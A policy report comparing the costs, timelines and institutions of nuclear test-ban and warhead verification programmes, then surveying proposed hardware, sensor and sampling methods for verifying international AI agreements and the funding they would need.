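New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend or replace it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. The treaty never required the methods described here. According to Plant, its inspectors used fairly simple radiation detectors, and only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. But the treaty's expiry removed the most obvious starting point for an agreement to count individual warheads.

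In 2026 Norway and Britain were still working together, but on how to make disarmament hard to reverse, a broader question than equipment. Wilton Park, a British conference centre, had hosted meetings on it for their foreign ministries in 2022 and 2023. At the 2026 five-yearly conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Norway presented a *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* on behalf of 39 countries, of which only Britain had nuclear weapons. The conference ended in May without an agreed document.

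Perry World House doubts that the superpower model of arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers. It proposes first seeking smaller agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces, where governments have shown more interest in cooperating. If governments follow that advice, a treaty that includes warhead inspection may take longer to reach.

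## Costs, timelines and institutions of the programmes compared

Seismic detection, satellite sensors and xenon detection each produced working field equipment within about ten years of first being funded. The treaty monitoring network took 24 years, and no treaty has yet used the equipment designed to inspect warheads.

| | Seismic detection | Satellite sensors | International Monitoring System | Xenon detection | Warhead inspection |
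|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First funding | 1959 | 1959 | 1976 (national), 1997 (shared) | Mid-1990s | 1967 |
| First working prototype | 1961 | 1961–62 | 1995 | By 2000 | 1997 |
| First operational use | Late 1960s | 1963 | 2000 | By 2004 | None |
| Treaty that used it | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, CTBT | Limited Test Ban Treaty | CTBT | CTBT | None |
| Highest yearly figure found | $66 million (1961) | $197 million (2020) | $126 million (2015) | $3.4 million (1997) | $12.5 million (1998) |
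| Same, in 2025 dollars | $711 million | $245 million | $171 million | $7 million | $25 million |
| Cumulative figure found | $464 million (1959–87) | $155 million (Vela only) | $3,146 million (1997–2025) | Unknown | $28.5 million (1997–99 only) |
| Same, in 2025 dollars | $3.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.6 billion | Unknown | $56 million |
| Lead institution | ARPA | ARPA, then the Air Force | CTBTO | State laboratories in four countries | National weapons laboratories |

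Some of these entries are rough proxies. For seismology, "operational use" means telling explosions from earthquakes above about magnitude 4.5, since stations had already recorded Soviet tests from 1961. The satellite prototypes were experimental detectors that the Atomic Energy Commission flew on the Air Force's Discoverer satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force. The $197 million for satellites was the entire budget of NNSA's office for detecting nuclear explosions. The xenon figure combines the US Energy Department's spending on radioactive particles and gases, and excludes spending by the other three countries.

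### Converting to 2025 dollars

The constant-dollar figures use the US consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U). It averaged 29.9 in 1961 and about 322 in 2025, so prices rose by a factor of 322 ÷ 29.9 = 10.77. Vela Uniform's spending rate of $66 million in fiscal 1961 is therefore about $711 million in 2025 dollars (66 × 10.77). Using the price index for the whole economy would make the result roughly a quarter lower.

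Totals are harder to convert because the result depends on when agencies spent the money. The National Research Council gives ARPA's seismic budget for each year from 1970 to 1987, so each year is converted separately. For the years before 1970, it gives only a total of $202 million. That is about $2.1 billion if converted from mid-1960s prices, but it could be anywhere from $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion. The Vela estimate also uses mid-1960s prices, and the International Monitoring System (IMS) estimate assumes equal budgets every year.

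The 1987 budget of ARPA's seismic programme was about half that of 1970 in nominal dollars, but less than a fifth after adjusting for inflation. The CTBTO's budget rose from about $126 million in 2015 to $139 million in 2025, but fell by almost a fifth in real terms. That comparison is approximate because the euro's exchange rate changed. The Energy Department's warhead programme received about as much in three years as Vela Uniform spent each month in 1961.

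### What the budgets leave out

Cost comparisons can depend more on what is counted than on inflation. For fiscal 1972, ARPA's nuclear monitoring office asked Congress for $36 million. The National Research Council gives a figure of $19 million for seismic research and arrays that year, and senators debating the programme put its budget at $9,993,000. The office had also taken on work such as submarine detection and tunnelling, which probably explains part of the gap.

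The office's figures come from a history of ARPA that the agency commissioned from Richard J. Barber Associates in 1975. The firm found "immense gaps" in the agency's files, especially before 1967, and relied heavily on interviews with former directors and managers. The Office of Technology Assessment could publish only broad categories of the Energy Department's verification research because the detailed breakdown was classified, and it left out national technical means altogether.

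Almost all the figures cover American spending. The Soviet Union ran its own seismic and warhead research, and France, Russia and Sweden each paid for a xenon system, but comparable budgets are not available. The totals are therefore minimums, and a low figure may reflect missing records as well as low spending.

### Technical delay and political delay

Technical delay is the time engineers need to reach the required performance, and political delay is the time lost while governments fail to agree, pay or grant access. The two overlap in practice because someone has to decide what performance a treaty requires.

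That problem arose at the start of the test ban talks. In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Richards and Zavales note that the panel had data from only one such explosion. The panel included no diplomats or political scientists but still judged the political benefits of a ban and the risks to the United States. Khrushchev at first rejected a meeting of technical experts, arguing that a test ban was a political matter. When the experts met in Geneva, the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

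If the requirement was the 1960 threshold of magnitude 4.75, seismic detection took less than ten years to meet it, and politics delayed the CTBT's opening for signature by nearly thirty more. ARPA's plans support this reading. In 1972 it expected to finish its verification research within about two years because the work was producing less and less. For a ban on all tests, the technical delay was longer, since specialists still had doubts in 1997 about detecting small concealed explosions.

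It took four years to develop satellites that could detect nuclear explosions in space, and nearly eight to develop ones that could detect them in the atmosphere. Governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty before either capability existed, so the development time did not delay it.

Most of the IMS's delay was political. Governments accepted continuous real-time data only after the Cold War, and the prototype data centre then took 20 months to reach daily worldwide coverage. Building the permanent stations has since depended on host governments.

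Working prototypes for xenon detection existed about five years after the laboratories started, but the technical delay has continued because the equipment is still less reliable in the field than required. Any expansion beyond the first 40 stations is also delayed for a political reason, since it can't begin until the treaty takes effect.

Warhead inspection has been delayed partly because engineers have not fully solved how to authenticate an information barrier or how to establish that the first warhead is genuine. Also, no government has yet asked for a finished system, so engineers have never had a fixed requirement to meet. By contrast, a team led by Sandia completed the neutron detector for the INF Treaty in 12 months once the treaty called for it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The detector was simpler, and the laboratories had already done much of the underlying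 research, so an information barrier would probably take longer even if a government ordered one.

### A defence research agency

ARPA was good at starting programmes. According to its history, about fifty managers each supervised an estimated $4 million to $5 million of research a year. They worked through the military services and outside contractors, and the agency owned almost no laboratories. Stephen Lukasik, its director from 1971 to 1974, thought laboratories would have tied up money and made it harder to take on new work. Having so few to support left ARPA free to back satellites, large arrays and digital processing when established specialists were sceptical.

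The agency was less good at keeping programmes going. It saw operating a system as someone else's job, which is partly why it treated its arrays as temporary. Spurgeon Keeny, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), complained that Vela had become "a business in itself" and gave policymakers masses of data without an overall picture.

ARPA also belonged to a department that wanted to continue nuclear testing. In July 1970 ARPA held a conference at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, on telling explosions from earthquakes. The programme manager, a respected scientist who favoured a test ban, wrote an optimistic summary of the results. In April 1971 the *Washington Post* reported, with some exaggeration, that scientists could now identify even the smallest tests. ARPA tried to withdraw the summary and issued a more cautious one. Three seismologists who had seen both versions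 said the original better represented their views, but only a small minority of the participants publicly endorsed the original.

Senator Clifford Case accused ARPA of suppressing scientific progress and proposed moving the Vela programme to ACDA. ACDA's director opposed the idea. Vela's budget of about $10 million was as large as ACDA's own, and ACDA officials doubted that they could manage the work or protect its funding. The Senate rejected the transfer by 45 votes to 33 in May 1972, after the Pentagon promised to continue the research.

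ARPA's history suggests that the Pentagon's interests influenced which problems received attention, though it does not find that the agency falsified results. For example, researchers stressed that a 20-kiloton test in dry, loose soil could look like a test of one or two kilotons in hard rock. They said much less about the evidence that the Soviet Union had no deposits of such soil deep enough to hide a test of that size. Even so, the programme had drawn little criticism of this kind for almost a decade, and the agency best placed to replace ARPA did not want the job.

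### Weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories had access to secrets and could test equipment on real warheads. They could also keep specialists employed between treaties and respond quickly to negotiators. Their weaknesses were that they were secretive, had a conflict of interest similar to ARPA's, and often developed devices before anyone had worked out the whole inspection system.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example of the last problem. In late 1989 four laboratories began a roughly $1 million study of how to monitor the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. They had still not delivered it several months after governments signed the treaty. Research on tags for mobile missiles had similarly concentrated on the tag and its reader rather than on how inspectors would use them.

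Although the laboratories were permanent, their funding was not fully secure. For fiscal 1991 the Energy Department asked for a 5 percent cut in its verification and control technology budget, but Congress approved an 18 percent increase after the laboratory directors testified that the request was too small. The laboratories had influential supporters, which university researchers mostly lacked.

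### An international organization

The CTBTO has been the steadiest operator of the four. Its member states have funded it every year since 1997, and its data are available to countries that could not build such a network themselves. By mid-2025 it had maintenance contracts or similar arrangements for 170 certified stations and noble gas systems. The CTBTO reports that it has trained more than 12,700 station operators and national data centre staff since 1999.

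Members share the cost through assessed contributions, which they are required to pay, but governments can still pay late, freeze the budget or delay the stations they host. A strategy for sustaining the whole network became a major focus only in 2023, when many stations were already ageing.

The organization also inherited much of its technology. The United States paid for the prototype data centre, and state laboratories designed the xenon systems. Experts from 25 national data centres are now testing software that the United States developed for its own centre. An international budget has supported such systems well, but it was not the main source of money for inventing them.

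### Universities and consortia

University researchers developed new methods, published openly and trained people, all at low cost. The Air Force's 1990s programme chose projects through scientific peer review and separately checked whether the work would be useful for monitoring. But the programme received funding only one year at a time, and universities could not operate a global network or handle most secret objects.

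Applied research suffered from having too many sponsors. In fiscal 1995, the Air Force laboratory that funded much of the outside research on nuclear test monitoring had $11.3 million from seven sources, including $3.67 million from the Energy Department and $0.15 million from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Energy Department supplied 45 percent of the next year's smaller budget. It then withdrew almost all its support for outside research, and no other sponsor was obliged to replace the money.

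NNSA's university consortia avoid some of this instability because each award lasts five years, but they still depend on a laboratory or agency to turn their ideas into equipment.

No single institution carried a technology from first idea to long-term use. ARPA passed its satellites to the Air Force, and the American data centre passed its software to Vienna. The Office of Technology Assessment examined a related problem, weak coordination between the American agencies that paid for research. One option was a lead agency that would propose a research agenda for the whole government, but it could not have enforced the agenda without controlling the money. Other options were to route most research funds through one agency or to appoint a research "czar", modelled on the organization that ran American missile defence research. A czar would have avoided some of the rivalry between departments,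 but someone would still have had to operate the finished systems.

### Where commercial parts helped

Engineers saved time when they could adapt parts that other customers had already paid for. The Montana array used telephone lines and an IBM computer. The first Vela satellites flew on Atlas-Agena rockets, which were also used for other missions. Xenon systems combine charcoal traps, compressors and radiation detectors that have many civil uses.

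The tags proposed for Soviet and American missiles used simple materials. Inspectors would paint a mixture of clear plastic and reflective crystals onto each missile, harden it with ultraviolet light and record the random pattern of reflections. It was harder to decide when inspectors would read the tags, who would keep the records and what a mismatch would mean.

Commercial parts also created problems. Manufacturers stopped making components that satellite sensors still needed, and a xenon station stood idle while staff waited for compressor parts. A modern commercial computer can be a disadvantage in warhead inspection because both sides have to examine everything inside it.

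### What the completed systems shared

Four conditions recur in the completed systems: a mission owner that needed the results, steady operators, a second use, and trials before a treaty.

| | Mission owner | Steady operators | Second use | Trials before a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic detection | Air Force | In Norway, but not Montana | Intelligence, earthquake science | Years of recording real tests |
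| Satellite sensors | Air Force | Yes | Attack warning, astronomy | Experimental detectors only |
| IMS | Member states | Yes | Tsunami warning | Three international trials |
| Xenon detection | CTBTO and national agencies | Yes, despite breakdowns | Tracking reactor accidents | No, the main trial came afterwards |
| Warhead inspection | None | Research teams only | Very limited | Many |

Trials do not explain which verification systems governments adopted. Warhead inspection was tested in Field Test 34, in measurements on real weapons and in several full rehearsals, but no treaty used it. By contrast, the main comparison of xenon detection systems began three years after the CTBT opened for signature. Trials did help the IMS, because the experts who had tested the procedures could recommend them to negotiators, but governments were already negotiating a ban.

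Steady operators mattered more after adoption. *VELA* credits the satellites with 21 years of treaty monitoring, which required people on the ground to run them and interpret the data. The warhead laboratories also kept some specialists for decades, but no inspectorate was waiting to use the equipment. The IAEA might have filled that role for weapons plutonium, but Russia and the United States never asked it to.

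The completed systems differed from warhead research most clearly in having an agency responsible for the mission and a use beyond treaty verification. The Air Force wanted to know about foreign tests whether or not a treaty banned them. Warhead inspection had few comparable users. Research on it gave British ministers some political benefit and trained a small number of specialists, but neither purpose required a finished system.

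This comparison cannot prove that a mission owner or a second use caused adoption. Warhead inspection was also the only one of the five that required a host to expose its most closely guarded objects. That alone might have prevented its use, even with a committed agency and plenty of money. The five cases are also not independent tests, because the IMS contains xenon detectors and builds on Vela's seismology.

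The sample also over-represents programmes that survived. Large, lasting programmes produced budgets, official histories and retired directors willing to give interviews, while abandoned projects usually left less evidence. Vela's seismic research was nearly abandoned. According to ARPA's history, the agency's monitoring office would very likely have closed by about 1974 if the argument over the Woods Hole summary had not made closure politically impossible.

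## AI inspection methods: what remains to be built and who pays

Most methods for checking how another country develops AI are still designs on paper or early experiments. They focus on AI chips, the specialized processors that developers install by the thousand in data centres. Developers need these chips both to train a model, by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well, and to run it for users. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

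*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Under the arrangement it describes, the host would declare what its chips had done. Inspectors would have to establish that the work took place as declared and followed the agreed rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no data centres were hidden.

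AI inspection resembles warhead inspection because the inspected material is secret. A model's weights, training data and code are valuable to rivals, so the host will not simply hand them over. Looking at the equipment doesn't help much either, because permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces that would let an inspector tell them apart (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

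### Security features in AI chips

Some AI chips already have functions that inspectors could use. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Confidential computing allows two parties to run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Each party encrypts its data, and the chip decrypts it only for the approved program. The chip then signs the result with a secret key to prove which program produced it. An inspector could test a secret model this way and see only a pass or a fail, much as an information barrier shows only whether a warhead passes inspection. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

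For a treaty, the chip would also have to keep a signed record of everything it ran. Inspectors could then trace a model back to the code and data used to produce it, and the host could not leave a job out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work, but the software would have to recognize models and data even if the host had disguised them, and nobody has solved that problem.

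Security is the larger weakness. Chip makers compete on speed, and stronger protection can slow a chip or delay its release. Researchers with small budgets have defeated hardware protections from leading companies several times, and a government could put far more effort into such attacks. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

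Inspectors may also distrust the company that made the chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, even if governments accepted the design.

### Network taps and power sensors

Separate devices would avoid some of these problems, because engineers could build them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips. A trusted computer then checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. For example, if the host says it is only answering users' questions, the chips should exchange much less data than in a large training run.

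*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a simpler use of the same difference. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that each group could still generate text but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would require access to the building and small changes to existing equipment, but no access to the host's code.

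The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a more ambitious device, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor could check the chip's work against agreed rules and, in some versions, stop the chip from breaking them. Governments may be reluctant to install a version that can stop the chip, since a rival that gained control of the processors could shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

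Taps that capture all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign closely guarded hardware. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. Inspectors cannot use encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. Researchers also do not yet have a complete method for proving from traffic alone that the chips did only the declared work.

Power meters and other analog sensors, which measure quantities such as electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, are simpler but provide less detail. Inspectors would use them for compute accounting, which means estimating how much work the chips did and subtracting the work the host declared. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model and produces large peaks when many chips work in step.

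If a data centre has 100,000 chips and sensors can account for their work to within 5 percent, the unexplained part could equal 5,000 chips running all the time, which is enough to count as large-scale use. This margin of error will matter more as developers learn to train the same model with fewer chips. Inspectors could reduce it by fitting a sensor to every chip, but this would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

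The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that early evidence suggests identifying the type of work from power readings may be trivial if nobody tries to disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult if a government is trying to cheat. These views are compatible, but a treaty needs a method that works even when a government is trying to cheat.

### Re-running samples of declared work

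An inspector could also repeat some of the host's computations. The host would first save records of its work and give the inspector a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from those records. The inspector could not read the records from the code, but could use it later to check whether the host had changed them. The inspector would then choose segments of the work at random, run them again on trusted computers and compare the results with the records.

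An inspector can detect a large fraud with a fairly small sample. If 1 percent of the segments are false and the inspector re-runs 300 of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to about 26 percent. These figures assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it.

Inspectors cannot yet safely assume that rerunning a sample of a host's calculations will expose false records. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different AI chips, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. A host might be able to prepare false records that fall within the tolerance, and researchers need better tests to detect them. Sampling also covers only the work that the host has declared, so inspectors would have to combine it with sensors or taps.

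The trusted computers do not exist either. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together, and that would release only agreed results. Inspectors who distrusted the host's type of chip could simulate that chip in software on their own machines, but one specialist told Baker and colleagues that this could take around 10,000 times as much computing.

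Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic idea behind the Princeton warhead method, might remove the need for a shared data centre, but IFP considers them currently far too slow for the largest AI systems.

### AI systems as inspectors

A trusted AI system could examine the host's code, data and models, follow up suspicious details as a human inspector would, give a short answer such as "no violation", and then have its memory erased. Human inspectors can't have what they learned erased. Ordinary software can protect the host's secrets, but its programmers have to foresee every test it might need.

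In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be capable enough to act as inspectors. That obstacle is shrinking, since IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Trust is harder to establish, because both governments would have to agree on the AI system and each be sure the other had not altered it. The host could also try to mislead the system with specially prepared material. IFP expects a continuing contest between such tricks and defences against them, and recommends checking the AI inspector's answers against other methods.

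### What inspectors could do without new technology

Governments could reach some agreements before all these devices are ready. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if the host let them in. Greater access can often replace missing technology, though it exposes more secrets.

Inspectors could also gather evidence by interviewing people who work on AI, and a treaty could protect and reward those who report violations. A large project is hard to hide from its own staff. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those who built and ran the data centres. But a government could restrict secret work to a small, closely watched group, and the work will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

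Harack and colleagues judged that rules on computations in data centres were not verifiable with the tools available when they wrote, but would be after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where secrecy would restrict inspectors even more.

### The research that remains

Baker and colleagues list the main unsolved problems for each group of methods. Re-running work is listed with analog sensors because the two methods would be used together.

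| Method | Analysis that researchers still have to develop | Equipment that someone still has to build or adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Identifying code, models and data that a host may have disguised; checking a scanned chip against its design files | Openly published, well-tested security designs, and AI chips that use them |
| Network taps | Proving from the traffic that chips did only the declared work | Suitable taps, and small groups of computers that both sides can guard |
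| Analog sensors and re-running | Detecting false code and data; predicting how fast a job should run and how much power it should use | Suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers |

Some of the equipment may already exist in usable form, and the paper suggests looking for it before designing more. Harack and colleagues add other tasks, such as finding out whether two governments could jointly supervise chip production, perhaps in an older factory with less sensitive technology. They also propose studying data centres in containers, which a military could move to secret locations after inspection.

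For each technology, Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the system, then having top specialists try to defeat it, and only then mass-producing it. The specialists might come from intelligence agencies or enter an international competition. This order makes good use of the specialists' limited time and avoids installing millions of flawed devices.

The RAND order could also be slow, because a chip that enters production only after several rounds of testing would then need years more to replace older chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend an early start on FlexHEGs, trusted data centres and systems for tracking chips. The RAND order works better for devices that technicians can add later, such as power meters, than for features that manufacturers have to build into the chip.

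Published estimates of the time needed vary. Harack and colleagues think some devices outside the chip might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and deploy. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one version of a FlexHEG. The shorter estimate is probably a best case for a simple device, since Harack and colleagues also say the cost and difficulty of installing network hardware on a large scale are unknown.

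### Which parts have private customers

The market for AI verification systems differs from the market for their components, as it did in nuclear arms control. According to an essay in IFP's *Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, demand for verification already exists throughout the AI industry. Developers want to prove that their models have certain safeguards without revealing how they work. Data centre companies want to show that nobody has altered their customers' work, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for.

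Yet the same essay says that companies are unlikely to develop the technology themselves, and IFP's 2026 report calls it "too far from commercialization for industry to solve on its own". This is compatible with customers wanting the benefits if no single company has the skills and incentives to build the tools. One of the benefits, public safety, is also a public good.

The customers in the essay also face weaker opponents than a treaty inspector would. The essay compares today's AI market to the used car market before odometers, when buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled. An odometer works because a buyer who distrusts the seller can still trust the manufacturer. Similarly, a bank that rents AI chips may distrust the data centre but trust NVIDIA. But a treaty inspector may face a government that can order the chip designer, the factory, the data centre and the user to cheat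 together. Baker and colleagues say this possibility is why most of their research problems had received little or no work by early 2025.

| Component | Commercial use | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chips | Protecting customers' data and developers' models | Resistance to a state that may control the manufacturer |
| Network equipment | Connecting chips and protecting traffic | Taps that both sides have examined |
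| Power meters and cameras | Managing and guarding data centres | Proof that the host has not altered the readings |
| AI servers | Training and running models | A site that rival governments can guard together |
| AI software agents | Writing and checking code | An inspector that both governments trust |

Regulation could create more customers for inspection technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI chips to verify their location so that the government could detect smuggling. To sell their products, chip makers would then have to pay for some of the technology. But a location check does not show what a chip is computing, and the American company making the chips would have little reason to satisfy a Chinese inspector.

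### Money and researchers so far

Philanthropists have provided most of the identifiable funding. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy said it expected to grant another $2 million to $10 million for security mechanisms in AI hardware, only some of which concern verification. Together these total $6.1 million to $14.1 million over two years. The figures leave out companies' spending on ordinary chip security, which is probably much larger, and any secret government work.

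Newer awards include a small grant for research on zero-knowledge proofs, listed by the funding platform Manifund (2026). It pays for a researcher at Sorbonne University in Paris to design ways of proving how much computing a training run used. The applicant asks for about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months, or $32,000 to $96,000 in total, and warns that the research may produce only methods that are secure but too expensive, or cheap but easy to defeat. Even that result would help a funder decide whether to spend more on the approach.

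IFP estimated in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called that figure optimistic. The CTBTO's data centre alone employs about twice as many. Many computer security specialists have relevant skills, so the field could grow quickly if someone paid them to switch to AI verification. For now, losing a few people or one funder could stop a line of research.

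### Proposals for a larger programme

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Money | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's *Launch Sequence* essay | A DARPA-style programme or a focused research organization | About $30 million over three years | A prototype at TRL 5–6 |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A US national laboratory, with a contract for NVIDIA | Not stated | New hardware, plus existing methods adapted to AI |
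| IFP's 2026 plan | A consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, with separate DARPA and science programmes | No overall figure | Tested equipment and a complete data centre |

The $30 million proposal focuses on hardware similar to FlexHEGs. Either DARPA or a focused research organization (a temporary, usually nonprofit body that works on one technical problem) could run the project. According to the essay, a focused research organization would probably move faster, while DARPA could pay several teams to try different designs. Either would publish its designs so that outsiders could look for flaws. After three years, industry would take over the prototype and finish the engineering.

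That budget looks small compared with equipment prices. IFP's later report puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. Ten racks would use up the entire $30 million, leaving nothing for staff. The programme would therefore need borrowed or donated hardware, or have to test most ideas on a much smaller scale.

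Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing the work at a national laboratory such as Sandia. The government would use a defence contract to bring in NVIDIA's chip designers. Because verification tools are less sensitive than powerful AI models, the staff would need less strict security clearances and could work with foreign researchers. The paper cites an estimate that 18 months of concentrated work could produce a convincing FlexHEG prototype.

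IFP's 2026 plan responds to a letter from that July, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The plan would create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI systems. The consortium would set technical goals, award grants and arrange shared testbeds, which are groups of real AI servers that researchers could tamper with and even break. Companies would donate much of the hardware.

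The consortium would also run two kinds of prize competition, one of which would offer small prizes for solving clearly defined problems, such as making zero-knowledge proofs faster. IFP cites an earlier competition, ZPrize, which paid out more than $4 million. Its entrants made such proofs between 2.3 and 11.3 times as fast on average, and 150 times as fast in one category. Scoring a device on whether it would defeat a determined cheat is much harder than measuring speed.

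For that reason IFP also wants a larger contest in which each team receives a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would give researchers an early form of the adversarial testing that Baker and colleagues recommend. It would also produce error rates, which most warhead exercises never did. IFP concedes that the contestants could not match a major intelligence service.

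The next step would be to build a complete data centre with inspection equipment and test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost. IFP gives no price for it. The nearest figure in its report is a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small data centre that could protect model weights from theft, or $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. These figures are only a rough guide, because IFP wants to keep the secure data centre separate from the one with inspection equipment, which may give thieves more ways in.

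Alongside the consortium, IFP wants DARPA to build complete prototypes in a programme modelled on Vela. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would pay for basic research, possibly through an existing $1.5 billion initiative for new research organizations. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden foreign data centres.

IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may distrust technology developed under American leadership, but considers speed more important. Baker and colleagues put more weight on developing the devices jointly and having both sides examine them. An American prototype might be ready sooner, but its designers would still have to convince a Chinese inspector that it contained no hidden functions.

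### What governments have funded and agreed

Public research money has so far gone mainly to related problems. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced a university research programme with CAISI for AI problems that industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial use. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the programme's subjects as understanding how AI systems reach decisions, keeping them under control and making them resistant to attack. Some of the results could help an AI inspector, but the programme does not cover checking how another country uses its chips. Griffin (2026), writing for a grant-listing service, expects awards of $750,000 to $3 million each, lasting up to a year.

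The US State Department has also offered arms control money for AI work. Its *DFOP0018449 Solicitation* made $4 million available in 2026 for two to five projects lasting up to two years. According to a summary by the contracting database Govly, the money was for preventing the misuse of AI models of molecules to make chemical or biological weapons. The offer is about as large as all the FlexHEG grants of 2024, so an arms control office can fund AI work on that scale when the work addresses a familiar type of weapon.

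Agreements between the US government and AI companies have progressed faster than research on treaty inspection. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord includes independent audits, and Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Auditors may need some of the same tools as treaty inspectors, but the accord does not give foreign governments the right to check anything.

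In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. China is not a signatory. According to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the declaration aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology. Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how governments will pay for them. The cargo project alone would cost several times as much as the philanthropic grants identified for AI inspection. It might help governments track chips, but it would not show what the chips compute.

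The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia's *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration.

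Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to restart AI talks, and officials met that September. Expectations were low. One analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought they might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages from both announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and do not mention verification.

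The next exchange was due by November 2026. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to discuss which inspection technologies each might accept, and whether the governments or a third party should operate them.

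## What the arms control record implies for funding AI inspection

The cost of AI inspection can only be estimated roughly, because nobody has written the agreement that inspectors would check. The estimates here draw on the costs of comparable nuclear work and on the prices that several AI proposals now include. They cover three stages: building prototypes, testing them against people who try to cheat, and installing and maintaining the equipment. The low figures are based on borrowed hardware and willing partners, and the high figures on competing designs and full-scale tests. Nuclear costs are in 2025 dollars unless noted.

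### Prototypes

At the low end, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) proposes a budget of about $30 million over three years for a single publicly backed programme.

The high figure is based on a research agency paying three competing teams to work on each of three approaches: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running. Each team would receive $3 million a year, which is within the range that *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gives for DARPA's one-year university projects. The nine teams would cost $27 million a year, or $135 million over five years. Allowing $50 million for IFP's proposed test cluster brings the total to $185 million.

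Two nuclear projects fall within this range. The US Energy Department's warhead programme spent $56 million between 1997 and 1999. ARPA's seismic array in Montana cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, or about $102 million today (10 × 322 ÷ 31.5, using the consumer price index). Like many AI proposals, the array adapted commercial parts to an unproven method.

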